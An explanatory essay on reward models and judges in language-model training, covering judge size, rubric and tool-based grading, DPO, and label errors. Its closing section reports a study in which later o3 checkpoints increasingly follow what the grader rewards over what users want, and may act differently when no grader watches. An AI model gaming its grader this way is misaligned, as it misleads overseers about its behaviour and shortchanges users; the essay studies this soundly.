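Training with the largest judge produced the best policy every time, but the benefit of a larger judge varied a lot. On questions about images, more than half of the improvement came from replacing the 7-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one. Going from 32 to 72 billion parameters added about four correct answers on a test of 191 questions. FLUX.1 gained only 1.2 points when the judge grew from 2 billion to 26 billion parameters.

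Training data mattered more than size for code. The 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained a better policy than a general-purpose Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, whose policy scored 29.3. The largest of the new reward models trained a slightly better policy than unit tests used directly as the reward, which gave 37.0. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's finer-grained scores, since a test suite gives zero to both a nearly correct program and a completely wrong one.

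Testing NVIDIA's claim about the gap between policy and judge requires varying the size of both. Wu and colleagues did this on a small scale with Seedream 3.0 and a version with about a fifth of its parameters. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter judge with a 26-billion-parameter one raised the full model's score by 3.2 points and the smaller model's by 1.8. Raychev and colleagues also generally got better policies when the judge was larger than the policy. These results favour NVIDIA's claim, but two image generators are weak evidence for a general rule.

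Wu and colleagues also argue that large judges resist exploitation, citing as evidence that their scores remained more varied late in training. Varied scores show only that the judge still distinguishes between images. The human ratings are stronger evidence that the images it prefers are better.

### Why InstructGPT used a small reward model

Ouyang and colleagues successfully trained a 175-billion-parameter policy against a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the policy's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Part of the improvement came from training the policy to imitate human-written answers before reinforcement learning began.

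The researchers had rejected a 175-billion-parameter reward model because its training was unstable and using it required a lot of compute. The instability was a particular problem because PPO's value function started from the reward model's weights. The smaller model trained reliably at many learning rates and led to equally strong policies in preliminary experiments. Using a smaller reward model became common practice. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes the reward model as usually much smaller than the language model.

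Two of these reasons are weaker today, because WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter run finished successfully and GRPO needs no value function. The finding that the small reward model trained equally good policies is harder to dismiss, but it comes from short runs. InstructGPT used 256,000 rollouts, enough for only 31 updates in the main reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses 8,192 per update. A short run gives the policy less opportunity to find the reward model's errors, especially with a KL penalty. A 6-billion-parameter reward model may therefore have been good enough in 2022 but inadequate for a long run with a much stronger policy.

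### Tasks that no program can check

A program can run unit tests or compare a final number with the right one, but it can't tell whether a condolence letter is kind or whether a long report leaves out the most important point. The reward for such tasks has to come from people or from a model that has learned to judge as they do. Judging a long report well takes roughly the knowledge needed to write one.

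Written rubrics have made this category smaller. A rubric breaks a task into separate criteria, and a program can check some of them even when it can't check the whole answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rubric for every question about an image. For a checkable criterion, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. For the other criteria, the same language model gives no credit, half credit or full credit.

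About 61% of the rubric criteria in the judge's training data were checkable. Policies trained with these rubrics scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 tests than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. The checkable share would probably be lower for advice or fiction, because image questions often have definite answers.

Program checks can also be fooled. Yu and colleagues wrote bad answers to trick the system, and it gave undeserved credit on 18% of the criteria, or 21% without the program's comparison. It was fooled more often on the checkable criteria (21%) than on the others (14%), presumably because a language model still has to extract the value and can extract the wrong one.

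A small judge with the right tools can do better than a much larger one. In Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, a 4-billion-parameter model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a second model of the same size scores each answer separately and can run Python code. The rubric contains hard rules, which an answer either obeys or breaks, and principles, each scored from 0 to 100. If an answer obeys $h$ rules and averages $\bar{p}$ on the principles, its reward is

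$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}.$$

The second term is always less than 1, so good style cannot make up for breaking a rule. An answer that obeys three rules and averages 10 out of 100 on the principles scores 3.10, which is higher than the 2.99 for an answer that obeys two rules and is otherwise perfect.

One prompt asked for advice on choosing a college and required the letter p to appear at least 15 times in the answer. One answer contained 16 and the other 13. The small judge counted the letters with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. An 8-billion-parameter judge without tools had the same rule in its rubric and chose the wrong answer in all six.

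Averaged over 11 groups of test questions, the small system ranked 69.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.8% for the best 32-billion-parameter judge. But the larger judge was well ahead on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions (94.7% to 85.4%) and JudgeBench's reasoning questions (79.9% to 72.9%). A tool can replace a lot of parameters when judging requires counting, but it helps much less with deciding which of two answers is more useful or better argued.

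### What recent models leave to learned judges

Two open models from 2026 still rely on learned judges for part of their training. NVIDIA uses verifiable rewards wherever it can for Nemotron 3 Ultra. For example, hidden tests check whether a software patch works, and a program checks whether the policy has resisted a malicious instruction. For chat, NVIDIA relies on the 550-billion-parameter judge. For instruction following, it uses programs to check some requirements and language-model judges to check others.

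NVIDIA also added preference-based rewards to its training for instruction following and factuality, to keep the policy from collapsing into narrow behaviour or overfitting to the checks. Here the reward model supplements existing checks instead of scoring tasks that have none. A policy rewarded only for obeying a word limit, for example, has no incentive to write well within it, so the reward model has to provide that incentive.

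DeepSeek (2026) no longer uses scalar reward models for DeepSeek-V4. Rules and test cases provide the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek writes rubrics and uses the policy itself as a generative judge. Reinforcement learning trains the same network both to answer and to judge answers.

The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. Its judge has almost three times as many total parameters as NVIDIA's, though it uses slightly fewer per token. DeepSeek doesn't have to store a second network, but it still relies on a very large reward model.

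DeepSeek reports that this arrangement gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human labels, but its description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge. The risk is that the policy and judge share the same mistakes. If the network has wrongly learned that hard-boiled eggs keep for five weeks, it will give that answer and then rate it highly. NVIDIA's judge has a milder version of this problem. It comes from an early version of the policy, but its weights stay fixed while the policy trains.

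### Choosing and labelling data for other models

A reward model can also improve a policy before reinforcement learning starts. To make chat examples for Ultra, NVIDIA sampled several answers to each prompt from GLM-5, another company's language model. An earlier generative reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and Ultra learned to imitate those answers. The reward model's accuracy matters far more than its speed here, because nothing else has to wait while it compares answers.

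Large judges can also produce training data for small ones. Liu and Wang trained their 4-billion-parameter judge on rubrics and judgements from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. For each of 41,388 pairs, the large model wrote a rubric and scored both answers without access to the dataset's preference label. Liu and Wang kept the 73% of pairs where the scores agreed with the label. In most of the discarded pairs, the large model had given the higher score to the answer the label marked as worse.

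This took about 83,000 judgements, roughly as many as NVIDIA's judge produces in 40 updates of the chat stage. The small judge reached 68.1% accuracy on the 11 groups of questions, compared with 71.7% for its teacher. Averaging five of its judgements per answer raised this to 73.5%. A team that plans thousands of policy updates can therefore save a lot of computation by using the large judge once and the small one after that.

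This is a good argument for having access to a large judge, but a weaker one for training a large reward model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a general-purpose language model that anyone can download. Skywork's small reward models also learned partly from general-purpose models. A team needs its own large reward model for this purpose only if general models don't already predict its preferences well.

The small judge may also inherit the large one's mistakes. Liu and Wang's filter removes judgements that lead to the wrong verdict, but it keeps those that reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

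### Changing the standard in writing

NVIDIA's judge accepts written principles, so staff can respond to a new weakness in the policy without retraining the judge. NVIDIA reports that this made its rounds of chat training much more flexible, but doesn't measure how much time it saved or how often the judge applied a principle correctly.

A model doesn't always have to be large to judge responses against written criteria, as the 4-billion-parameter judge shows. How much size helps probably depends on the criterion. A program can check "Use fewer than 200 words", but judging whether a response follows "Explain this to a beginner without being condescending" requires a good understanding of both the subject and the reader, which a large model is more likely to have.

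A judge's overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well it handles criteria. Liu and Wang trained their rubric writer further by rewarding it whenever its rubric led to the preferred answer. Accuracy rose by one point, but the rubrics became less like those written by experts. On instruction-following prompts, agreement with the expert rubrics (measured by F1, which accounts for both missing and superfluous criteria) fell from 46.3 to 38.1. In some rubrics, vague criteria such as accuracy replaced explicit ones such as writing entirely in Spanish. A team that wants to steer a judge with principles should therefore test it on pairs of answers where a principle changes which one should win.

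### Doing without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons directly. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, $\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

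The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which would be impossible to compute, cancels out:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

The policy's own probabilities replace the reward model's scores. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy has made the chosen answer ten times as likely as it was under the frozen copy and the rejected answer a tenth as likely. The implied gap in reward is 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30), or 0.46, which gives a predicted probability of 61% that the chosen answer is preferred.

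With 70 billion parameters per network, DPO needs 1,260 GB of memory for the policy and its frozen copy, not counting activations. This is half of what PPO needs for its four networks of that size. DPO also doesn't require the policy to generate answers during training.

In return, the team gives up feedback on the policy's current answers. The comparisons are fixed and usually contain answers from older models. If the policy starts inventing references halfway through training and none of the comparisons includes an invented reference, nothing in the loss directly discourages it. A reward model can score the new answers and may give lower scores to those with invented references. It can also score answers to unlabelled prompts, pick the best of several answers for a user, and train the next policy.

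DPO doesn't prevent over-optimisation either, since the gold score rises and then falls much as it does with an explicit reward model. Many teams therefore still use a reward model to label new pairs of answers. Liu and Wang sampled eight answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter policy, used their judge to pick the best and the worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. The policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 57.9, compared with 56.6 when the same judge provided the rewards for GRPO. DPO can therefore work well in place of the reinforcement learning algorithm, but the quality of its pairs still depends on a judge.

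Plain DPO is probably enough for a team with plenty of recent human comparisons and a modest goal, such as a consistent tone. A reward model becomes easier to justify as training gets longer and the policy moves further from the answers people have labelled.

### Mistaken labels

A larger reward model predicts labellers' preferences better, including the mistaken ones. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the wrong answer scores higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A small network might miss this pattern, but a larger one trained on more comparisons will get closer to 0.41 and reward the mistake more consistently.

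The coding experiments show how much labels can matter. Zhu and colleagues trained one reward model on solutions to problems with carefully verified tests and another on solutions to problems with machine-written tests, which more often let wrong programs pass. A policy trained against the first reward model solved 16.0% of problems from the programming site CodeForces, compared with 11.6% for a policy trained against the second. The two sets of problems also differed in other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

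A strong model can sometimes find wrong labels before training, as when models reversed labels for Skywork. This works when the model is more accurate than the labellers. It doesn't help if the model and the labellers make the same mistakes, or if nobody can tell which answer is right.

### A policy that learns to please its grader

Even with correct labels, a policy can learn to infer what its grader rewards and produce that. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. If a policy learns that its grader rewards a certain coding style and adopts it, it may be doing so to score well, or because it has inferred that users like the style too.

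*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes between these explanations. The researchers trained models on invented documents that described the grader as wanting one thing and the users or developers as wanting another, then observed which preference each model followed. They needed this contrast because changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would have left both explanations open.

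They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. One run can't show how common this shift is, and safety training might reduce it.

A larger and more accurate reward model's scores would match what people want more often, so the grader and the user would conflict less. But if the policy has learned to follow the grader, it will still do so when the two conflict. It may also behave differently in deployment, when no grader is scoring it. A larger reward model doesn't address either problem, and a test that looks only at the policy's scores would not reveal them.
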